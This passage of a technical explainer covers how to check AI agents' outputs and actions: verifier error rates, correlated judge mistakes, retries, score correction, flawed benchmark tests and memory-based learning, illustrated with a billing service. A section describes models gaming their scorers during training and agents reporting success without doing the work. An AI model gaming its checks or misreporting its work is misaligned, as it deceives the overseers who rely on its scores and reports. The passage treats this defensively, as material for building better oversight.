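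He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human approval, and setting targets for how thoroughly people review changes as well as how many they review. For the billing company, this means treating 2,000 requests a day as the most its staff can review carefully. If they must approve 4,000 in the same hours, each request gets half the time, and approval is weaker evidence that the request is sound.

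### Checking an agent's actions

The timing of a check matters as much as its type, because an agent can do harm that can't be undone. Before an irreversible action, such as a payment or a deletion, the harness should hold the exact command until a check accepts it. Checking the agent's description of the command isn't enough, because the agent can describe a command as "refund the duplicate charge" when it contains the wrong account number. The records can also change after the check. If an employee refunds the same charge before the agent's command runs, the customer is paid twice. The payment software should therefore check again when it makes the payment and refuse a second refund for the same charge.

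After an agent takes an action that staff can reverse, software can compare the resulting state with the intended one. For example, a £40 refund should produce one new payment of £40 to the right account and no other change. This comparison also catches an agent that reports success without doing the work.

Checking the result leaves the agent free to reach it by any permitted route, whereas a list of expected steps may exclude valid routes. In one VerifierBench task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that listed the permitted tools but left out a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes. The check rejected all nine valid solutions. Across tasks that involved checking an agent's interactions and their results, the checks that models wrote accepted only 27.7% of valid solutions on average.

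A dry run carries out the action on a copy of the data, or lists the changes without making them. Suppose an agent has to delete accounts that closed more than seven years ago. If the company expects about 400 deletions and the dry run lists 40,000, someone can stop the agent before it deletes anything. A dry run takes little work when a realistic copy already exists. It misses effects outside the copy, such as emails to customers, and any changes to the live data since the copy was made.

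### A stack of checks for the billing service

The company first needs to know how good the checks must be. The input detector described earlier flags 650 requests a day, so staff have time to handle 1,350 rejected answers. If the flagged requests are about as hard as others of their kind, the service gets about 8,665 of the 9,350 unflagged requests right and 685 wrong.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
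|---|---|---|
| Before the checks | 8,665 | 685 |
| Rejected and passed to staff | 673 | 677 |
| Delivered | 7,992 | 8 |

These figures just meet both the staff limit and the limit of 1 wrong answer per 1,000 delivered. Together, the checks may accept at most 1.2% of wrong answers (their false acceptance rate) and reject at most 7.8% of right ones (their false rejection rate). The company can then choose its checks as follows:

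1. Sort a sample of wrong answers by cause. Suppose that, of the 685 daily errors, 400 involve a wrong amount or date, 200 apply the wrong rule and 85 answer a question the customer didn't ask.
2. Make the answers easier to check. The model puts the amount, dates, tariff code and rule into separate fields, and ordinary software inserts them into the reply.
3. Choose the check that establishes most about each kind of error. Software recalculates amounts and dates from the billing records and confirms that the rule applies to the customer's tariff. A judge compares the answer with the question.
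4. Run the cheapest checks first, and pass an answer to staff as soon as one rejects it.
5. Try every check on right answers in several wordings and on wrong answers of each kind, including attempts by customers to manipulate the judge.
6. Add up the false rejections. Five checks that each reject 3% of right answers could together reject up to 15%, about twice what staff can absorb.
7. Keep the fixed software rules for refunds, whatever the other checks conclude.

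Suppose the software catches all 400 wrong amounts and dates and 190 of the 200 wrong rules. That leaves 95 errors for the judge, which would have to catch 87 of them to stay within the limit. If it caught only half, about 48 wrong answers would reach customers each day, roughly six times the limit. The company would then have to stop the service from answering some kinds of question on its own. It could start with those whose answers depend most on free text, if staff can fit them within the 1,350.

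## Measuring how often the checks are wrong

The billing company's checks may accept at most 1.2% of wrong answers and reject at most 7.8% of right ones. To test this, staff label a sample of answers as right or wrong without knowing the verifier's decisions, then compare their labels with those decisions. The company needs both error rates because overall accuracy can mislead. A verifier that accepts every answer from the service would be correct about 92% of the time but catch no errors.

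A small sample can't establish a low false acceptance rate. If a verifier rejects all of 100 wrong answers, its true rate could still be 3%, since a verifier with that rate would reject all 100 about one time in 20. To show that the rate is below 1.2%, the company would need the verifier to reject all of about 250 wrong answers. If 8% of answers are wrong, staff would have to read more than 3,000 ordinary answers to find that many. They could write deliberate errors instead, but those may be easier to catch than real ones.

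Mistakes by staff also distort the result. Suppose a sample of 1,000 answers contains 80 wrong ones, the verifier is perfect, and staff mislabel 2% of the right answers, about 18, as wrong. The verifier correctly accepts those 18, so it appears to have accepted 18 of 98 wrong answers, or 18%. A second person should therefore recheck every answer that staff marked wrong and the verifier accepted.

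In this example, a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The company runs it on all 10,000 daily answers without the input detector, then adds a second verifier with the same error rates.

| | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 9,200 | 800 | 8% |
| One verifier | 8,740 | 80 | 0.91% |
| Two with independent errors | 8,303 | 8 | 0.10% |
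| Two that share mistakes | 8,303 | 48 | 0.57% |

If the two verifiers' errors are independent, together they just meet the limit of 1 wrong answer per 1,000 delivered. In the last row, the second verifier catches only 40% of the wrong answers that the first one missed, and the service delivers almost six times as many wrong answers as the limit allows.

### Why a second verifier may add little

The second verifier catches 90% of all wrong answers in both of the last two rows. In the last row, though, it catches 688 of the 720 that the first verifier caught and only 32 of the 80 that the first verifier missed. Testing each verifier separately can't reveal this, so the company has to run both on the same answers and look at the ones where the first was wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes the correlation between judges' errors among its measures of reliability.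 If the first verifier has a false acceptance rate of 10%, the company needs 1,000 labelled wrong answers to find about 100 that the first verifier missed, which is enough to estimate the second one's catch rate on those to within about ten percentage points.

Language models share mistakes partly because they learn from much of the same text, so they can have the same gaps and misconceptions. They may also rely on the same outdated records, and some wrong answers are plausible enough to fool almost any reader.

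*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed public data in which eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, only around 15% would have got past that many.

Taking more votes didn't help on these problems. A majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for one call, and the share of problems that ended with a right answer barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine calls instead of one reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised the final success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points. A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already believe, so it makes errors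 more likely on wrong answers that most judges accept and less likely on those that most reject.

Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, had three AI judges rate how comprehensive the answers were. Their agreement coefficient was 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The low human agreement makes that average a poor standard, which must account for some of the weak correlation.

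The most encouraging evidence is in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which compared the mistakes of three leading judges. On average, the mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on records of coding agents' work. If overlap means the mistakes two judges share as a fraction of all the mistakes either makes, independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by roughly 4% and 7%. So the mistakes are far from independent, but a second judge would still be right in about two thirds to three quarters of the cases the first gets wrong. If that held for the billing service, 22 to 27 wrong answers a day would get past both verifiers.

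### Trying again until something passes

When the verifier rejects an answer, the service could keep generating new ones until one passes. This works well on questions the model usually answers correctly but badly on hard ones, because each new attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

Suppose 10% of attempts at a hard question are right, and the verifier has a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate of 5% each. On any attempt,

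P(right and accepted) = 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

P(wrong and accepted) = 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

The verifier accepts 14% of attempts, and 0.045/0.14 = 32% of those are wrong. The number of attempts doesn't enter into this share. Iyengar gives the general formula for the probability of delivering a right answer within N independent attempts, where a is the probability that an attempt is right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all:

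P(right answer delivered) = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

| Attempts allowed | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 36% | 17% | 47% |
| 10 | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| 20 | 65% | 31% | 5% |

As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, which is 68% here. To get the share of wrong answers down to 1 in 1,000, the company would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.01%.

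When requests vary in difficulty, repeated attempts make the delivered answers worse on average. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, the model answers 900 correctly 99% of the time and the other 100 correctly 10% of the time. With one attempt each, the verifier passes 861 answers, of which about 5 (0.6%) are wrong. With unlimited attempts, all 1,000 requests eventually get an answer, and about 33 (3.3%) are wrong. Customers now receive the model's answers to hard requests that would otherwise have gone to staff, so the company should allow only one or two attempts before handing a request over.

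Real data show a similar ceiling. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, made thousands of attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right on 98% of them. Iyengar reports that the majority answer was right on only about 43%.

Choosing the highest-scoring attempt can work better than choosing any attempt that passes, because the highest-scoring answers may be much more reliable than the average accepted one. On MATH-500, a combined score from many verifiers picked a right answer 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same score picked a right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call. Iyengar addresses this with a labelled pilot of a few dozen attempts per task. His method uses the pilot to estimate the error rates and their correlations, then chooses how many attempts and checks to run.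 On tasks outside the pilot, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

### Correcting a judge's score

If a judge marks 90% of answers as right, the true figure is probably different, because the judge rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects:

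observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, an observed rate of 90% corrects to (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70/0.75, or 93.3%. This judge understates accuracy above 80% and overstates it below. It also shrinks differences, so a new version that is four points better will appear three points better.

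The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Write θ for the corrected rate, p for the observed rate on n answers, q₁ for the sensitivity measured on m₁ right answers and q₀ for the specificity measured on m₀ wrong ones. The variance of θ is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the judge marks 2,000 answers, and staff have labelled 200 right and 200 wrong ones to measure its error rates. The corrected estimate of accuracy then has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from about 89% to 97.5%. Four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers it marks as right, because most of the answers are right. Labelling 350 right answers and 50 wrong ones instead would narrow the margin of error from 4.2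 points to 3.5.

Lee and colleagues tested a refined version of this interval in 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at the few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

Labelling ordinary answers directly may still be better than using a judge. If staff used the same 400 labels on a random sample of the service's answers, the margin would be about 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found none accurate enough to beat direct labelling. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A judge has a further advantage if the company can reuse the judge's measured error rates for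 several versions of the service, but that requires the rates to stay the same.

The correction still works if the share of right answers changes, but it fails if the new wrong answers are harder for the judge to recognise than the old ones. In a conference poster, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates and correcting for them separately within groups of answers, for example by length. The billing company could group answers by type of question. A corrected share of right answers above 100% is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong or that the sample is too small.

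An ordinary judge is still unsuitable for confirming the limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000. Even if staff labelled 10,000 right answers, the uncertainty in this judge's sensitivity would leave a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, six times the limit.

### How accurate judges are

The largest comparison of judges so far is Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 language models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments of which of two answers was better. Besides the percentage of agreement with the benchmark's labels, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

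κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The billing verifier that accepts everything has 92% observed agreement and 92% chance agreement, so its κ is 0.

On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, the best judge agreed with people 85% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for such gaps, can explain only part of this one. They describe the three possible labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as about equally common, so chance agreement is about a third. At that rate, 85% agreement should give a κ of about 0.77. Their percentages leave out the comparisons that people called ties, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

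Their other findings don't depend on this. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.875, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked twentieth, down from fifth on MT-Bench. A judge that is good at predicting which answer people prefer may be poor at spotting which one is right. A judge can also be consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed it every pair in both orders. Earlier studies had found a large preference for longer answers, but here it was very small.

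Norman and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning and used a single prompt, so judges may do better in practice. More importantly, the judges chose the better of two answers rather than deciding whether to accept one, so the study doesn't provide a false acceptance rate for a verifier like the billing company's.

Peng and colleagues tested accept-or-reject decisions directly. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each pairing one output with one written requirement. Two independent groups of people decided whether each output met its requirement, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

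| | Research reports | Coding agents' records |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
| Best judge | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| People, before disagreements were settled | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the people, which is strong evidence that judges can be useful, but that accuracy isn't enough for the billing service. A balanced accuracy of 94.7% means the two error rates average 5.3%. If both were 5.3%, the judge would let through 36 of the 685 wrong answers that the input detector leaves each day, more than four times the limit. RuVerBench also leaves out requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to check from the evidence, and a deployed judge will have to handle those too.

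Small changes to the setup had large effects. Telling the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised one model's score on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Asking about four or five requirements in one call lowered every tested model's score on those records, often by more than ten points. Running the same judge several times and taking the majority vote helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. The company should therefore measure a verifier again whenever its prompt changes.

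### Whether checking is easier than answering

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* tested models on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and problems with several steps, and found that they were often worse at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. This challenges the assumption that checking another model's work is easier than doing it. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. They judged more accurately when given explicit criteria.

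Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the opposite for simple facts. They taught invented facts to two sizes of model from each of four families, then tested whether the models could state a fact and whether they could judge if a version of it was correct. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and kept the ability to recognise them better than the ability to state them during later training on other facts.

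Both results can hold because the tasks differ. Recognising a name takes less knowledge than producing it, but finding one wrong step in a long calculation may require redoing the calculation. This is another reason to leave the billing service's arithmetic to ordinary software.

Davidson and colleagues also retrained the models on a new answer to an old question. The models then stated the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new one. A judge that relies on its memory could likewise accept last year's price as well as this year's, so it should always be given the current record.

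The direction of a verifier's errors also depends on its type. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers used in training language models. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in unexpected forms, while language models usually err towards accepting wrong ones. In one study on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as a trained verifier that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, so the company can't infer its own checkers' error rates from their type.

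### Tests also make mistakes

Wrong code can pass its tests because tests cover only some inputs. Iyengar looked at programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and used a much larger collection of tests to find the wrong ones. Of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% had passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by the stronger GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the better a model was at the problems, the more often its wrong programs passed. This is probably because a weak model's mistakes show up on almost any input, while a stronger model's show up only in unusual cases that the original tests leave out.

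The same thing can happen with verifiers that give a score. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 trained verifiers accepted wrong answers more often from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that each verifier accepted 90% of each model's right answers, the difference disappeared. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to reset. Iyengar therefore advises measuring a verifier again whenever the model that generates the answers changes. Most of the models in his data are old, but Gupta and Joshi describe another verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the generating model became stronger.

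Widely used benchmarks have both kinds of error. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a model has fixed it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

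The tests can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which, for 28.5% of the sampled problems, an automated search found a solution that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Removing the tests that reject correct solutions would not catch these wrong ones.

The billing company should have someone read the cases in its own test set that every version fails, since the expected answers may be wrong. They should also read a sample of the cases that every version passes, because a passed test gives people no reason to check it.

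### When a model games its scorer

Measured error rates describe ordinary mistakes, but a model can also earn a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scorer instead of doing the intended task. This is especially dangerous in training, because training strengthens whatever behavior the scorer rewards.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to cause them. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the reward on a random 40% of the training questions. The model still reached 72% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Random errors give a model no consistent shortcut to learn. In another experiment, the verifier had a flaw that the model could learn to trigger, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% while the model kept collecting rewards. The two experiments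 used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

A verifier can pass a test on ordinary answers and still fail once a model has trained against it. The developer therefore needs a second check that isn't used in training or in choosing answers, and people to read a random sample of high-scoring outputs. A widening gap between the training score and the second check's score suggests that the model is gaming the verifier.

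Gaming also makes it hard to state how capable a model is. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 properly, games the scorer on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70% if the gamed attempts count as successes, 50% if they count as failures and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves them out. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the agent might otherwise have completed some of those tasks properly. Leaving them out may remove the hardest tasks.

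METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three time horizons instead of one and did not consider the figures robust.

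## Learning from use without changing the model's weights

The billing company's staff answer up to 2,000 requests a day that the service couldn't handle, but a frozen model learns nothing from their answers. If one customer asks today how the hourly tariff applies on bank holidays and another asks the same question tomorrow, staff have to answer both unless the service saves the first answer in its persistent state.

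### Forms of persistent state

In the simplest form, the harness leaves the full history of earlier tasks in the context, and the model rereads all of it before it acts. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared this with more selective designs. One was a notepad that the model edits and sees again at every step. Another was Mem0, which extracts short memories from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant to the next step. A third was ACE, which keeps a playbook of advice and revises it after each task.

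An agent can also store whole cases, each recording a request, what the agent did and how it turned out. Later, the agent can find a similar case and adapt its solution. It can also store skills, which are reusable procedures, often with program code, such as a script that splits a bill when a customer changes tariff mid-month.

| Form | Writing | Retrieval | Revision | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
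| Full history | The harness appends everything | The model reads all of it | Later text can only contradict earlier text | The oldest text goes when the context is full |
| Notepad | The model edits one page | The harness shows the whole page | The model rewrites lines | The model drops lines, sometimes by accident |
| Retrieved memories | Software extracts short statements | A search returns the closest few | A new statement replaces an old one | Software removes single entries |
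| Playbook | The model adds advice after each task | The model reads it before the next task | The model edits advice that failed | The model or a fixed rule prunes entries |
| Stored cases | The harness saves request, answer and outcome | A search returns similar cases | Staff correct the saved answer | Software removes the case |
| Skills | The model writes a procedure | The model chooses by the skill's description | The model edits the procedure and retests it | Developers remove the file |

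The forms differ mainly in how early they discard information. A notepad forces the model to decide today what will matter next month, whereas the full history postpones that decision but costs more to read. If each of N tasks adds L tokens, the model reads about

L · N(N + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 40 tasks of 5,000 tokens each, that is 4.1 million tokens instead of 200,000. Providers often charge less for text that they have processed recently, which softens the increase. But the billing service handles 10,000 requests a day, and at 500 tokens each, one day's history would fill a million-token context five times over. It would also put one customer's conversation in front of the model while it answers another. The service therefore needs a selective form.

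Skills take more work to write well. SkillLearnBench's *Leaderboard & Analysis* compares four ways of generating them: in a single pass, with the agent's own feedback, with a teacher's feedback, and with a method called Skill Creator. It scores the skill, the agent's steps and the final outcome separately, which is sensible because a well-written skill doesn't help if the agent never opens it.

### What this kind of memory can and can't hold

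Staff can inspect most persistent state by reading it. Suppose the store contains the incorrect note "On the hourly tariff, bank holidays count as Sundays". An employee can find the note, see which conversation it came from and delete it, and the next request will run without it. This doesn't require retraining the model. The company can also back up the whole store each night and restore an earlier copy. However, deleting a note doesn't retract answers that customers have already received or remove its content from summaries the model has already written using it.

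Persistent state helps only if the model can use it after reading it. Some know-how is hard to put into words, and even written information may not be enough. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a set of simulated banking tasks on which the best published models succeed only about 40% of the time, even with the essential documents already in the prompt. The models struggle to follow the documents through a long conversation, and more notes may not fix that.

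### Measuring what experience adds

A high score on the fortieth task doesn't show that an agent learned from the first 39, since it might have scored just as well at the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once with its state wiped before every task. For task t, the gain is the difference in reward:

gain(t) = reward with experience(t) − reward without experience(t)

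The domains score rewards on different scales, so the researchers divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

Here R_with and R_without are average rewards, and R_max is the highest average reward possible. In one domain, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 without it, out of a maximum of 1. Its normalised gain was 0.346/0.795, or 43.6%.

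Normalised reward uses the same formula but replaces R_without with the score of one fixed system, GPT-5.4 without memory. It measures a system's overall performance, whether that comes from learning or ability.

### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark, published in June 2026, has 301 tasks in six domains. The tasks in each domain share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training. Two or three experts checked that each domain was realistic and learnable.

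| Domain | Tasks | Hidden structure | Changes during the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | All the channels in use, including silent ones | More channels become active after scans 30 and 60 |
| Software repair | 19 faults | Layout and conventions of the code | A second code repository after fault 9 |
| Disease survival | 20 reports | Factors that affect survival in every study | A new study every four reports |
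| Database questions | 40 questions | Table layout and oddities in the data | A migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed strategies of three opponents | Four changes of opponent |
| Sales forecasts | 12 forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of price | A different shop's data each year |

Only the database has a single change exactly halfway through. Asawa (2026) explains in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that the team chose not to simply put existing test questions in a row because solving one competition mathematics problem gives an agent nothing it can use on the next.

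These are the main results, with the cost of one run through all six domains:

| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
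| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history led on both measures, ahead of every dedicated memory system. ACE did worst for its price, gaining less than half as much as GPT-5.4 with full history while costing more than three times as much.

The paper's conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory is still a little too strong. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full history tied on gain. Claude Code, which keeps one long conversation and compacts it as it grows, came within the margin of error of first place. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, whose figures differ slightly, shows it tied with the first-place system on gain at 24.1%. The margins of error for gain are also too narrow, because the researchers averaged five runs with experience for almost every system but ran the version without experience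 only once, and the margins leave out the random variation in that single run.

The ranking changes from one domain to another. With the same model, Mem0 gained about 1.5 times as much as full history on the database questions, but only about half as much on radio monitoring. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of winnings) without any memory and 340 with its full history. When it kept its own notes in a notepad, it won only 115, nearly two thirds less than without memory.

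Gain can mislead when read alone. In the disease domain, the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest reward of all 12 systems but the highest gain, because it had done even worse without its notes. A developer needs to know the gain, the reward and the cost.

Asawa also warns that these sequences may be too short to show the limits of full history. That seems right, since the longest has 120 short hands of poker, and the billing service gets 120 requests in under 20 minutes.

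### A database that changes halfway

The database task shows most clearly what an agent has to learn and unlearn. The agent answers questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews and may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with far fewer queries.

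After question 20, the database changes without warning. One table is renamed and loses some of its rows. Electronics prices move to a new column, but the old column still holds the old prices. An agent that uses the old table name will at least get an error, but one that uses the old price column will get an outdated price that looks plausible.

Asawa and colleagues report that leading systems often kept early wrong beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They don't give separate scores for the questions before and after the migration, so the size of the effect is unknown. They split each system's gain into the part from the first task of each new stage and the part from the remaining tasks. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history gained almost nothing on those first tasks, which suggests that what they had learned didn't carry over. The evidence is limited because each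 run of the database task has only one question right after the migration.

### Professional tasks with feedback

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses longer assignments. One task has five successive levels, in which the agent reviews a chip design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, documents its security and writes the notice to customers. The best combination of harness and model passed 47.7% of all levels with feedback and a second attempt, compared with 42.2% with a single attempt and no feedback. Across all 17 combinations, the median improvement from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points.

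Unlike gain, these scores don't separate learning from initial ability. The 5.3 points include the benefit of a second try, which could help even an agent that remembers nothing. The exam's designers say that measuring what an agent keeps from one task to the next would require repeating the run with the harness reset before every task. Their main results don't include that comparison.

The results at each level don't settle the question either. The median share of tasks passed falls from 62.5% at level one to 8.3% at level five, but the average checklist also grows from 19 items to 37, and a submission must satisfy every item. An agent that forgot nothing and got each item right 98% of the time, independently, would pass 68% of the short checklists and 47% of the long ones. The median chance of passing a level after passing the one before rises from 55% to 80% as the levels progress. This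 rise could reflect selection rather than learning, because the agent reaches the later levels only on tasks that suit it.

The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another called OpenClaw. The weights were identical, so the difference came from the surrounding software, although the two harnesses differ in more than their memory.

### Learning from corrections

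Tablan and colleagues (July 2026) found clearer improvement in a narrower setting. They compared three versions of an agent that handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each. All three could search about 700 policy documents, and the first had no other memory. The second was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, while the third also received the right sequence of actions after each failure. These two versions wrote their lessons after each conversation ended, as rules of the form "when the customer's situation is this, do that", and had to search for them in later conversations.

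| Average success over four attempts | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Learning from success or failure | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Learning from corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |

Tablan and colleagues report that corrections improved results by a factor of 2.6 for Mistral Large and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral Large, the weaker model, had the larger factor but the smaller normalised gain, at 11% compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the improvement came on later attempts. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

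These results are compatible with the modest ones from Continual Learning Bench because the tasks and feedback differ. In the banking study, a simulated customer repeats the same request in different words, and the correction contains the exact actions required. In Continual Learning Bench, each new task is different, so the agent has to infer what it shares with earlier ones. The feedback there is usually a score or an error message, though the disease domain gives no score.

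The banking study also offers evidence that lessons from one task didn't help with others. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by late in the first round it had dozens of lessons from earlier tasks. Yet first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule.

The researchers reject the objection that the agents merely stored answers, because the rules also helped a different model. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the rules Mistral Large had written. This shows that the rules weren't tied to one model's habits, so a company could replace its model and keep the rules. The study didn't test whether they help with new kinds of request.

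Mistral Large didn't always reuse a right answer that had been stored. After the model passed a task while learning from corrections, it passed the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The study also used perfect feedback and ran each condition only once, and its authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

Help with recurring requests is still useful for the billing service, because many customers on the hourly tariff will ask the same few questions and staff already write the corrections.

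### How stored experience goes wrong

Stale facts are the most predictable problem. When the company raises a price, every stored answer that quotes the old price becomes wrong, and as with the old database column, nothing in the answer shows that it is out of date.

An agent can also draw too broad a lesson from one result. One agent that Asawa and colleagues tested was forecasting sales of a bed frame in New York. After one score, it decided that it had overestimated demand and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next, it decided that it had underestimated demand and predicted growth of about 16% a year, to 580. The two scores were 0.945 and 0.936, and neither was specific to bed frames. A billing agent could make the same mistake if it saw one customer with a faulty meter get a refund and noted that customers on the hourly tariff qualify for refunds.

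Sometimes the agent doesn't use the right information even though it is in the store. In the disease domain, an agent with a notepad had seen earlier studies that measured the characteristics of 28 patient groups. When a new study left those characteristics out, the agent decided that the groups didn't apply and gave all 28 the same survival estimates. The search can also miss stored information. If an answer needs three stored facts and the search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the model gets all three only 73% of the time.

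As the store grows, searching it becomes less reliable. If it holds twelve near-copies of an old rule and the search returns ten entries, the corrected rule may not be among them. Summarising, or compacting, the store keeps it small but discards details. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts.

Finally, false information can get into the store. The model may save its own wrong answer or a customer's false claim that the company now waives late fees. Once saved, the error affects every customer whose request retrieves it, instead of just one. If 50 people a day are affected, a single entry causes about six times as many errors as the company's limit allows.

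### Maintaining the memory

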